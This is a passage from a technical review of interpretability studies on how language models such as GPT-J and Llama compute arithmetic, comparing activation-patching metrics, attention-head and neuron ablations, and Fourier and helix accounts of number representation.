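If the late MLP layers produce results, they should matter less in a model that can't do the calculation. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with 29 question templates covering different combinations of two operations, such as "What is the difference between n₁ and the ratio between n₂ and n₃?" GPT-J answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers chose the smaller Pythia 2.8B for training because it needs less computing power. Before training, it answered 0.9 percent correctly.

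They fine-tuned it for two passes through a set of questions built from 1,000 operand triples for each template. None of these questions appeared in the set used to measure effects. The fine-tuning took about an hour and raised accuracy to 39.7 percent.

Before training, the only notable MLP effects were in the early layers at the operands and in the final layer at the last token. After training, notable effects appeared in the middle and late layers at the last token, much like those for two operands. The late layers' share of the effect rose from 13.5 to 24.7 percent.

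This is the study's only comparison of the same model with and without an arithmetic skill, so size and architecture can't explain the difference. But the indirect effect measures how far a replacement moves the model towards the right answer. A model that almost never finds the right answer has little information about it anywhere, so a weak effect at the late site is almost inevitable. The experiment shows where the result appears once the model can calculate it, but not whether training changed the late MLP layers, the attention that supplies them, or both.

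The control was also less clear than with two operands. In the fine-tuned model, the late share fell only from 24.7 to 13.6 percent when the answers matched. One possible reason is that these problems have an intermediate result, so two problems with the same final answer can require different quotients or products along the way. If late MLP layers also hold these intermediate values, swapping the layers' outputs would disturb the calculation even when the final answers match.

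*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this from a newer model, LLaMA 3.2-3B. It uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix before the final layer to see which tokens rank highest at that stage. On problems with several operators, the intermediate result became the top-ranked token for 2,799 of 4,401 prompts. It first appeared between layers 16 and 27, and in every case it reached the top only after the MLP block.

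### Retrieving numbers and facts

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the late MLP layers in GPT-J are important specifically for arithmetic, whenever the model outputs a number, or whenever it outputs anything.

For number retrieval, Stolfo and colleagues used questions like the earlier one about Paul's apples and pens, in pairs that differed only in the item asked about. GPT-J answered 86.7 percent correctly. The largest MLP effect was at the name of the item asked about. A weaker site appeared at the last token in layers 14 to 20, overlapping with the arithmetic site, but the late share was 8.7 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for arithmetic. They inferred that producing a number is not enough to explain the large role of these layers in arithmetic.

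Besides the need to calculate, the two tasks differ in whether the prompt contains the alternative answer. Both prompts in a retrieval pair contain the same two candidate answers, so the model may give the wrong one a fair probability even before any replacement, which would keep the ratios in the formula small. In arithmetic, the alternative answer usually does not appear in the question. This difference could account for some of the gap between 8.7 and 40.2 percent.

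For comparison, Stolfo and colleagues also tested factual questions, using six relations from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, with 100 pairs of subjects for each. The prompts in a pair asked about the same relation for different subjects. For example, one might ask which country has Paris as its capital, and the other would ask the same about another city. GPT-J's accuracy was 65.0 percent, close to its score on arithmetic. The main MLP effects were in early layers at the subject, and the late share was 4.2 percent.

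This result agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that MLP layers at the subject tokens are important for factual recall, although they had placed the peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. They also corrupted the input differently and had to restore ten MLP layers at once to see a substantial effect. Stolfo and colleagues replaced one layer at a time, so they could easily have missed a set of layers that each contribute a little to recalling a fact. The low share still indicates that no single late MLP layer at the last token plays the role for facts that layer 19 or 20 plays for arithmetic.

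### Overlapping neurons in layer 19

A model can use the same layer for two tasks but rely on different neurons within it. Stolfo and colleagues examined layer 19 of GPT-J, the late layer with the largest effect on every task. They replaced each of the 4,096 entries of its MLP output separately and ranked them by indirect effect. To keep the possible answers the same, they limited the number tasks to values from 1 to 20. They compared the top 400 neurons for each pair of tasks.

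Two random rankings of neurons would share 9.8 percent of their top 400, or about 39. The rankings for arithmetic with numerals and arithmetic with number words shared 50 percent, or about 200. Arithmetic shared 22 to 23 percent with number retrieval and 9 to 10 percent with factual recall, which is about what chance would give.

Half of these neurons are shared even though "7" and "seven" are different output tokens, which suggests that many of them respond to the quantity and not just to the token the model has to produce. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines the same question for symbols, text and code. The overlap with retrieval is more than twice chance, so some of the neurons probably help output small numbers regardless of how the model obtained them.

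Stolfo and colleagues point out that the comparison ignores the size of the effects. If 20 neurons accounted for most of the effect, the other 380 in the ranking would still count equally. It is also hard to tell whether 50 percent is high without knowing how closely the results from two separate samples of numeral questions would agree.

### Between the operands and the answer

The map shows where replacing an output changes the answer, but not what happens between the model receiving the operands and producing the result. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* that mediation analysis finds modules that can produce the right output but is not suited to studying intermediate steps.

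For example, if the MLP layers before layers 19 and 20 had already worked out 32, and these two layers only made it easier for the model to output, replacing their outputs would still move the answer to 32. The same-answer control can't rule out this possibility, because a layer that amplifies the result becomes less important when the results match, just as a layer that computes it does.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) places the addition earlier in GPT-J. According to their analysis, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the operands to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 use that representation to raise the logit of the answer. This fits well with the earlier measurements, in which Stolfo and colleagues found that layers 14 to 18 were sensitive to the operands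 even when the answer stayed the same, as layers that do the adding should be. On this reading, the peak at layers 19 and 20 marks the start of the output stage, and the addition happens just before it.

Baeumel and colleagues looked for intermediate steps in GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, by applying the logit lens after each attention and MLP layer. On additions with results up to 520, the first operand was the top-ranked token after at least one attention layer in 49 percent of questions, and the second operand in 45 percent. Neither was among the top predictions after any MLP layer. The correct answer became likely only around layers 35 to 40, although for numbers below 100 it emerged as early as layer 26.

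They also replaced attention outputs at the last token, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single operand or in the operator. The answer was most sensitive to layers 12 to 19. The division between attention and MLP layers therefore also appears in a larger model, using a method that doesn't rely on Stolfo and colleagues' formula. In 64 percent of cases, however, only one of the two operands appeared as a top prediction. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model represents the other less explicitly, in a form the logit lens doesn't detect.

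They found no such division in GPT-2 XL, where operands appeared after both attention and MLP layers. That model got at most 8 percent of the problems right, compared with 79 to 100 percent for GPT-NeoX-20B. They consider the division crucial for successful arithmetic. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ more than tenfold in size, so the division could equally be something that larger models have for other reasons.

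One limitation Stolfo and colleagues list is that their map can't show which heads carry the operands, because they replaced the output of each attention layer as a whole. Later studies took up this question. In Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues narrowed the transfer to attention layers 15 and 16.

All the questions were also short and synthetic. In a word problem, the model has to identify the relevant numbers and the operation before it can calculate, and the map doesn't cover those steps.

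Because LLaMA was tested only on single-digit results, it remained unclear whether the account holds when a Llama model has to produce a longer number. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested three-digit results in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Following the 2023 study, they first identified the layer at which operand information reaches the last token, then searched only the MLP layers from there on. In Llama-3-8B, the search began at layer 15 or 16, depending on the operand.

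Within these layers, they selected neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, such as the units, and replaced only that activity with the same neurons' activity on another problem. For example, if the model is solving 347 + 231, which equals 578, and the replacement activity for the units neurons comes from a problem whose answer is 773, the model should answer 573. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the answer changed to the predicted number in 51 percent of problem pairs for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The main experiments avoided problems with carries, in which the digits depend on one another.

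## How much of the map came from the metric, 2023 to 2024

The map of GPT-J depends on both the model and how Stolfo and colleagues made the contrasting prompt and scored each replacement. In September 2023, four months after their study appeared, Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter. They tried different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the results on five tasks from earlier research: recalling facts, completing the sentences about John and Mary, comparing years, completing Python documentation, and arithmetic in GPT-J.

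### Rerunning the GPT-J experiment

For arithmetic, they used bare expressions such as "25 + 7 =", each after two solved examples. The operands ran from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication. They left out division, GPT-J's weakest operation. They drew 200 prompts, discarded those the model got wrong, and patched one MLP layer at a time, only at the last token. The rerun therefore covers one of the four sites in the original map.

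They scored the patches in three ways: with the 2023 formula, by the change in the right answer's probability, and by the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. When they used the formula and replaced the operands, they got much the same profile as Stolfo and colleagues, including a very sharp peak. They traced the sharpness to the formula's first fraction, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, a tiny number.

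Suppose a patch adds 0.049 to the probability of the right answer on each of two prompt pairs, A and B, which differ only in what that probability was before the patch.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.001 → 0.050 | 0.010 → 0.059 |
| Probability of the rival answer | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.5 |
| Score from the 2023 formula | 24.6 | 2.55 |
| Change in the right answer's probability | 0.049 | 0.049 |
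| Change in the logit difference | 4.09 | 1.96 |

The formula gives ½ × (0.049/0.001 + 0.1/0.5) = 24.6 for pair A and ½ × (0.049/0.010 + 0.1/0.5) = 2.55 for pair B, so pair A contributes about nine tenths of the average.

Within one pair, the denominator is the same for every layer, so it scales the profile but hardly affects which layer scores highest. It matters more when researchers average over prompts or compare conditions. For example, Stolfo and colleagues linked the different peak heights of the four operations to how well GPT-J performs each one. The denominator could produce the same pattern, because a model that gives 53 more probability leaves less for 32, which makes the peak taller.

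The formula also exaggerates peaks, because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. If three layers raise the log probability of 32 by 1, 2 and 4, the first fraction is 1.7, 6.4 and 53.6. The strongest layer has four times the effect of the weakest on the log scale, but looks 31 times as strong on the plot. Plotting the plain change in probability would give the same ratios between layers.

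The peak stays in the same place when the metric changes. Stolfo and colleagues found the same sites when they checked their results with log probabilities. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For problems with different answers, their check therefore already measured changes in logit difference.

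### Components that work against the answer

Some components lower the right answer's logit, and a probability score can miss them. Two heads in GPT-2 small do this in the sentences about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda corrupted these sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They found both heads with logit difference but only one with probability. The right name's probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to count, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and they found neither head with probability but still found both with logit difference.

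Replacing both operands in an arithmetic problem is more like replacing all the names. The 2023 formula has a similar lower limit on scores. With pair A's starting probabilities, a component that works against 32 can't score below −0.7, while a helpful one can score 24.6. If GPT-J has components that push against the right answer, the original map could hardly have shown them.

Heimersheim and Nanda give another reason to prefer logit difference. Apart from the final rescaling, a component's output adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to the logit of 32 can raise its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or from 30 to 76 percent. Subtracting the rival answer's logit also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. An MLP layer that raises the logits of all numbers equally helps the model answer with a number,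 but not choose 32 over 53.

The metric can also change where a computation seems to happen. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the MLP effects at the last token of a fact's subject with those at its middle tokens. When they replaced the subject, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the effects at the last token were larger by probability (1.74 times) but smaller by logit difference (0.77 times).

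Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run starts with a high probability for the wrong answer and a patch can improve the metric just by damaging the model. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, 53, a probability of 0.6 in the corrupted run and the right answer, 32, a probability of 0.001, and that the clean run reverses these figures. A patch that scrambles the output might leave 53 at 0.05 and 32 at 0.002. The logit difference has moved a quarter of the way to its clean value, although the model is still very unlikely to answer 32. The 2023 formula would give this patch a score of 6. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately and calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

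### Noise or other numbers

Zhang and Nanda also compared token replacement with Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise to token embeddings. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the operands concentrated the MLP effects up to four times as sharply as adding noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave the sharper result, with peaks two to five times as high. The clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject instead, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower to another landmark. They give no rule for predicting which method will produce the sharper map on a new task.

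Noise often leaves the right answer with some probability. In the sentences about John and Mary, the right name kept a probability of 0.13 after noise, compared with 0.03 after the swap. The same happened with arithmetic in GPT-J, so the small denominator mattered much less there under noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a model can recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

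Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because the model never saw such inputs in training. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from the heads that copy the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name 58 percent of their attention on average. After noise, they gave it 26 percent and the other name 21 percent. Restoring the output of the earlier heads that normally steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap of names, but only about half of it after noise.

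For the comparison of years, they either replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01, as Hanna and colleagues had done, or added noise to them. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on 300 prompts. Measured by logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, and three were the same. Measured by probability, replacement found three and noise found seven, with two in common. Their table shows more overlap than they suggest when they describe the heads the two methods found as mostly different.

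Whether the noise results match earlier findings depends on the metric, although Zhang and Nanda consider them inconsistent. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists eight attention heads in the manually identified circuit for this task. Measured by probability, six of the seven heads found with noise are on the list, twice as many as with replacement. Measured by logit difference, four of the five helpful heads found with replacement are on the list, compared with two of five for noise. Hanna and colleagues used the 01 replacement in their search, so any bias in the list should favour replacement.

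The logit difference for this task is also unusual, because Zhang and Nanda define it as the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years. If the starting year ends in 32, there are 67 later endings and 32 earlier ones. A head that raises every year's logit equally therefore still gets a positive score, even though logit difference is supposed to exclude such components.

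Some findings were the same regardless of the method. In the documentation task, which used a four-layer model, two heads stood out with both kinds of corruption and all three metrics, and they usually had the largest effects.

### Patching several layers together

Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring a window of MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done, with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring the layers together typically raised the peak by at least 20 percent. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

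They suggest two possible reasons. Restoring several layers may stop corrupted information from passing through the window, or the layers may do something together that none can do alone. A probability score can also produce a gap when the layers do not interact. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the logit of an answer that starts at 1 percent. Separately, each raises the probability by about 1.7 percentage points, for a total of 8.4, but together they raise it by 59. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison also covered logit difference.

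The map of GPT-J does not have this problem, since Stolfo and colleagues replaced one layer at a time.

### What later arithmetic studies measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, using logit difference instead of probability, and patching single layers before windows of several layers. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn. In the sentences about John and Mary, patching missed at least two of the three heads that copy the right name when the repeated name was changed, but found all three with almost every combination of method and metric when the first two names were changed instead. In arithmetic, researchers can similarly vary one operand, both operands or the operator.

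Arithmetic researchers have since mostly used contrasting prompts instead of noise, but they have not settled on one metric. For the benchmark *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues, including Stolfo and Belinkov, gave each question a fixed contrasting prompt and used logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's advice. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied how models detect arithmetic errors by pairing solutions with and without a mistake and comparing the logits of "valid" and "invalid". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, also uses a form of logit difference.

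Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same term for a different measure. They changed one operand and measured how far a patch raised the right answer's logit, without subtracting a rival answer's logit. A component that raises the logits of all numbers would therefore score well.

A result in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) shows how misleading a single logit can be. The study scores heads by how much patching them changes the model's whole output distribution, and also lists logits and probabilities. On one multiplication word problem, the logit rose from 20.58 to 21.94, which would have raised the probability from 16.4 to about 43 percent if all other logits had stayed the same. The probability reached only 19.6 percent, so other tokens' logits must have risen too.

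The 2023 formula is also still in use. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used it to find important layers, heads and neurons in four models, with randomly chosen problems as the contrast. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) used it again. Both studies keep only problems the model answers correctly, which probably makes the denominators even smaller.

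The 2026 study shortlists neurons by their mean score plus one standard deviation, then ranks the shortlist by mean score. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose scores vary more, although the study says it favours those with consistent effects. A single prompt with a tiny denominator in the score formula can inflate both the mean and the standard deviation.

Both studies test the selected neurons with a different measure, the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so their final results don't depend only on the 2023 formula. This measure also has a problem, because adding the same amount to every logit changes it but not the model's probabilities.

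Other studies check whether a patch produces a specific predicted answer. In digit-by-digit experiments on Llama-3-8B, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the neurons for the hundreds digit in ten layers at once. This raised the average probability of the predicted sum from 0.23 to 45.79 percent, a result that applies to the whole group of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) transfers sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, a patch from 6+8 should make the model answer "February", because month 14 is February of the next year. Llama-3.1-8B gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time on all three kinds of question.

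Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to search for components, because many components may contribute without any one of them changing the top answer. They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a hypothesis, which is how these two studies use predicted answers.

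## From layers to single heads and neurons, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 maps identified layers, but an attention layer in Llama-7B contains 32 heads and an MLP layer contains 11,008 neurons. In autumn 2024 two groups studied individual heads and neurons, and both found that a small share of them accounts for most of a model's success on short problems. Other researchers described what these parts compute in terms of digits, waves, rotations or parallel paths, and these descriptions overlap despite their different names. Unlike the 2023 study, most of this work counts neurons after the MLP's nonlinearity.

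### Removing one head at a time

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, tested all 1,024 heads of Llama-7B one at a time. For each head, they set its parameters to zero, ran the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, and then restored the head. A head with zeroed parameters adds nothing at any position, so this amounts to zero ablation.

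Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percent. Only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more when removed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 74.8 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Without layer 17, head 22 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Without layer 15, head 9 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
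| Without layer 14, head 19 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

Head 22 of layer 17 matters most for addition, and head 19 of layer 14 for division. Multiplication has no comparable head. Removing the most important head for multiplication lowered accuracy on one-digit products only from 93.0 to 86.7 percent.

Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7. They point out that the same head matters most for one-, two- and three-digit problems. They also compared additions with a carry, such as 15 + 37, to additions without one, such as 15 + 32. Removing the head reduced accuracy by 57 percent relative to the original with a carry and by 59 percent without, so the head does not specialise in carrying.

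A head that only moves an operand to the last token would give the same results, because solving any of these problems requires the operands. A head also seems poorly suited to storing a table of sums. It transforms each position's vector separately, so it has little means of looking up the pair 5 and 2 unless an earlier layer has already combined them.

GPT-J does not have such a bottleneck for addition. Its accuracy was 97.0 percent with all heads intact and stayed between 94 and 98 percent after the removal of any one of the five most important heads. But its subtraction accuracy fell from 78.6 to 41.8 percent without head 9 of layer 13.

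### From a head to the neurons behind an answer

To find out why removing a head does damage, Yu and Ananiadou compared each neuron in the intact model with the same neuron in the model without the head. They call this comparative neuron analysis. The importance of a neuron is

importance = log p(w | x + A + mv) − log p(w | x + A)

where x is the residual stream entering the layer at the last token, A is the output of the layer's attention, m is the neuron's activation and v is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream when active. The probability p(w | …) comes from applying the unembedding matrix directly to the sum, as in the logit lens, and w is the token the model predicts. The score is therefore the rise in the answer's log probability from adding this neuron's output alone. Ranking neurons by how far the score drops without the head takes far fewer runs than patching every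 neuron.

For "3+5=", the top three neurons are in layers 19, 25 and 28. The logit lens decodes the layer 28 neuron's output vector as "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit" and "acht". Without head 22 of layer 17, the neuron's activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95.

Yu and Ananiadou describe a chain of four stages:

1. Neurons in early layers add features to the vectors at "3" and "5".
2. Attention layers convert these features and carry them to the last token.
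3. The arithmetic head activates late neurons associated with "8".
4. The earlier of these late neurons activate later ones, and together they raise the probability of "8".

For the first stage, they selected 1,953 of the 176,128 neurons in layers 0 to 15. The outputs of these neurons decode as numbers or operations only after passing through an attention layer's matrices. Disabling them reduced accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction by 53.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same number of random neurons.

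The third stage tested the 99 most important late neurons for each problem. Disabling them eliminated all correct answers, while disabling every other neuron in layers 17 to 31 eliminated only 3.9 percent. The set of 99 changes with every problem, and the predicted answer determines which neurons are in it. The experiment therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to output a particular answer once the earlier layers have finished their computation, not that the same 99 neurons do all the arithmetic.

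The evidence for the fourth stage is weaker. Disabling the earliest of the 99 neurons reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8 percent on average in Llama-7B, but by only 1.9 percent for subtraction in GPT-J.

### A circuit for each operation

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and used four-token prompts such as "226 - 68 =", without solved examples. After ranking heads and MLP layers by activation patching, they tested whether the best ones suffice. They replaced the output of every other component with its average over arithmetic prompts and calculated faithfulness:

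F = (N(circuit) − N(none)) / (N(model) − N(none))

N is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and N(none) is the value of N when averages replace every component. With all the MLP layers included, six heads gave a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

Nikankin and colleagues take an average of 0.96 to mean that the circuit accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance. However, if the right answer has a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one has 20, N is 0.975 even though the model answers wrongly. A high score shows that the right answer's logit is close to the highest, but the circuit may still get fewer than 96 percent of problems right.

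Three heads appear in all four circuits. At the last token, head 2 of layer 2 attends to the operator, head 13 of layer 15 to the second operand and head 21 of layer 16 to the first. Blocking earlier attention into the operator and operand positions did not affect the circuit, so each head copies information about a single token.

This matches the timing that Baeumel and colleagues found by patching whole attention layers. Later studies removed heads from layers 15 and 16.

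Nikankin and colleagues next trained classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. The classifiers succeeded only at the last token, from layer 16 on, so the group patched individual MLP neurons in those layers. Faithfulness was still high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer (about 1.5 percent), or 3,200 per operation, and set the rest to their mean activations. Two operations shared on average about 70 percent of their neurons (an intersection over union of 54 percent).

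### Sorting neurons into rules

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. They applied the logit lens to its output vector to find which numbers it promotes. Neuron 9208 in layer 31, for example, is active when the sum lies roughly between 240 and 270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

They call such patterns heuristics and define five types. Range neurons respond when an operand or the result falls in an interval. Remainder neurons respond when one of these numbers leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5. Pattern neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 6 in the tens place. A fourth type responds to identical operands. The fifth, which applies only to division, promotes two to four unrelated results. Neurons that respond to a single operand often do not promote plausible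 answers themselves, and probably pass information to later layers.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covers k problems, the program listed the k problems on which the neuron was most active or, if the rule promotes results directly, contributed most to the right answer. It assigned the neuron to the rule if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the listed problems. This classified 91 percent of the important neurons.

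The threshold is easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. An even first operand occurs in about half of all problems, so a neuron with random activity would already overlap with that rule by about 50 percent. The program also tries many rules on each neuron. The 91 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence than the knockout experiments that the rules describe the neurons well.

### One sum as a vote

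Rules of this kind can pick out a single answer only in combination. For 187 + 67 = 254, for example, four groups of neurons might be active. One group promotes results from 240 to 270, another promotes numbers with 5 in the tens place, a third promotes even numbers, and the fourth promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

| Candidate | 240 to 270 | Tens digit 5 | Even | Remainder 4 | Votes |
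|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 252 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 259 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 264 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 354 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Only 254 satisfies all four rules. If each matching rule adds 2 to a number's logit, 254 is about seven times as probable as a number that satisfies only three. Without the even-number rule, 254 and 259 would tie. A real model has thousands of neurons with overlapping rules, so it can still produce the right answer after losing one neuron.

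### Knocking out the rules

In their first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed every neuron assigned to one rule and measured accuracy on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on the others fell by less. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that still apply and partly to neurons that are inactive on some problems their rule should cover.

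In the second experiment, they started from a problem instead of a rule. They listed the rules that apply to its operands and correct answer, then disabled the neurons that fit these rules best. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons associated with rules that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested.

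Both experiments support the claim that neurons matter for the problems their rules cover. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that models do arithmetic without algorithms, because an exact addition algorithm would also need neurons that are active for particular results, and disabling those neurons would do the same kind of damage.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined wrong answers. On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the problems it got right, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. This suggests that the rules are imprecise, although an algorithm running on noisy signals would fail in a similar way.

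According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, earlier work shows that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected. The two knockout experiments measured only arithmetic, so they can't show this.

### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

For their digit-swapping experiments, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons for each digit position by Fisher score. The score measures how well a neuron's activation separates problems with different digit pairs in that position, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3 in the units.

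The swaps also work in models other than Llama-3-8B, with varying success. In OLMo 2 7B, the answer changed to the predicted number in 44 to 64 percent of problem pairs, depending on the operation and digit. In Llama-3-70B, this happened in 15 to 33.5 percent of pairs for addition and 7.5 to 20.5 percent for subtraction. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time. It had no units group in the pass that produces the hundreds digit, which would be expected if it computes the units digit in a later pass.

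These groups are much larger than Nikankin and colleagues' sets. In Llama-3-8B, on average about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups. The replacement experiments show that a group as a whole controls a digit, but many of its neurons may respond to that digit without affecting the answer.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for repeating patterns in which numbers each layer promotes. They mainly studied a GPT-2 XL model that they had fine-tuned on addition to 99.7 percent test accuracy. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP output of layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. Its contribution to the logits forms a wave with a period of 2 when plotted against the numbers from 0 to 520.

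Any such pattern of logits is a sum of waves with different periods. Across the last 15 layers, waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and the MLP layers also produced strong waves with long periods. A long wave peaks broadly around 108, which gives the approximate size of the answer, and the short waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing either the long or the short waves from the outputs of all attention layers, all MLP layers or both.

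| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the account. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

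Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the answer and attention layers mainly do the exact part of the computation. The table supports the claim about MLP layers better than the claim about attention. Removing short waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 points and removing them from the MLP layers lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. This resembles the OR gate described earlier, because each type of layer can partly make up for the loss of the other.

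The short waves probably come from pretraining. GPT-2 XL showed no such waves when trained only on addition from random parameters, and it reached 94.4 percent accuracy. GPT-2 small reached 54 percent when trained this way, but 100 percent when Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained number embeddings.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves into a geometric account. They model the residual stream at a number a as a fixed matrix C multiplied by

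B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a dial that takes T steps to go round. Together with the first entry, which grows steadily with a, the dials form a "generalized helix".

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with ten steps, 25 is at 180 degrees and 7 is at 252. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. On the dial with a hundred steps, 25 is at 90 degrees and 7 is at 25.2, so the sum is at 115.2 degrees, the position of 32. The first dial gives the last digit precisely, but neighbouring numbers on the second are so close together that a small error in the angle can give the wrong number.

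Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, but inserted vectors calculated from the helix formula instead of recorded activations. For addition in GPT-J, the helix vector for the first operand raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

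The helix explains addition and subtraction better than it explains some other tasks. For integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the nine directions along which the vectors vary most recovered more of the effect than the nine-term helix did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads together gave 84 percent of the effect of patching all 448. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the operands, five output the sum, and four do both. This fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding that no single head in GPT-J is essential for addition.

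Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could still complete 80 percent of prompts when they kept 1 percent of its neurons and replaced the rest with averages. When they replaced the inputs to the kept neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model performed about three quarters as well as with the real inputs.

These experiments show that the model represents the operands and the sum in this form, but not how it computes the sum from the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal role in Llama-3.1-8B than in the two older models they tested.

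### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

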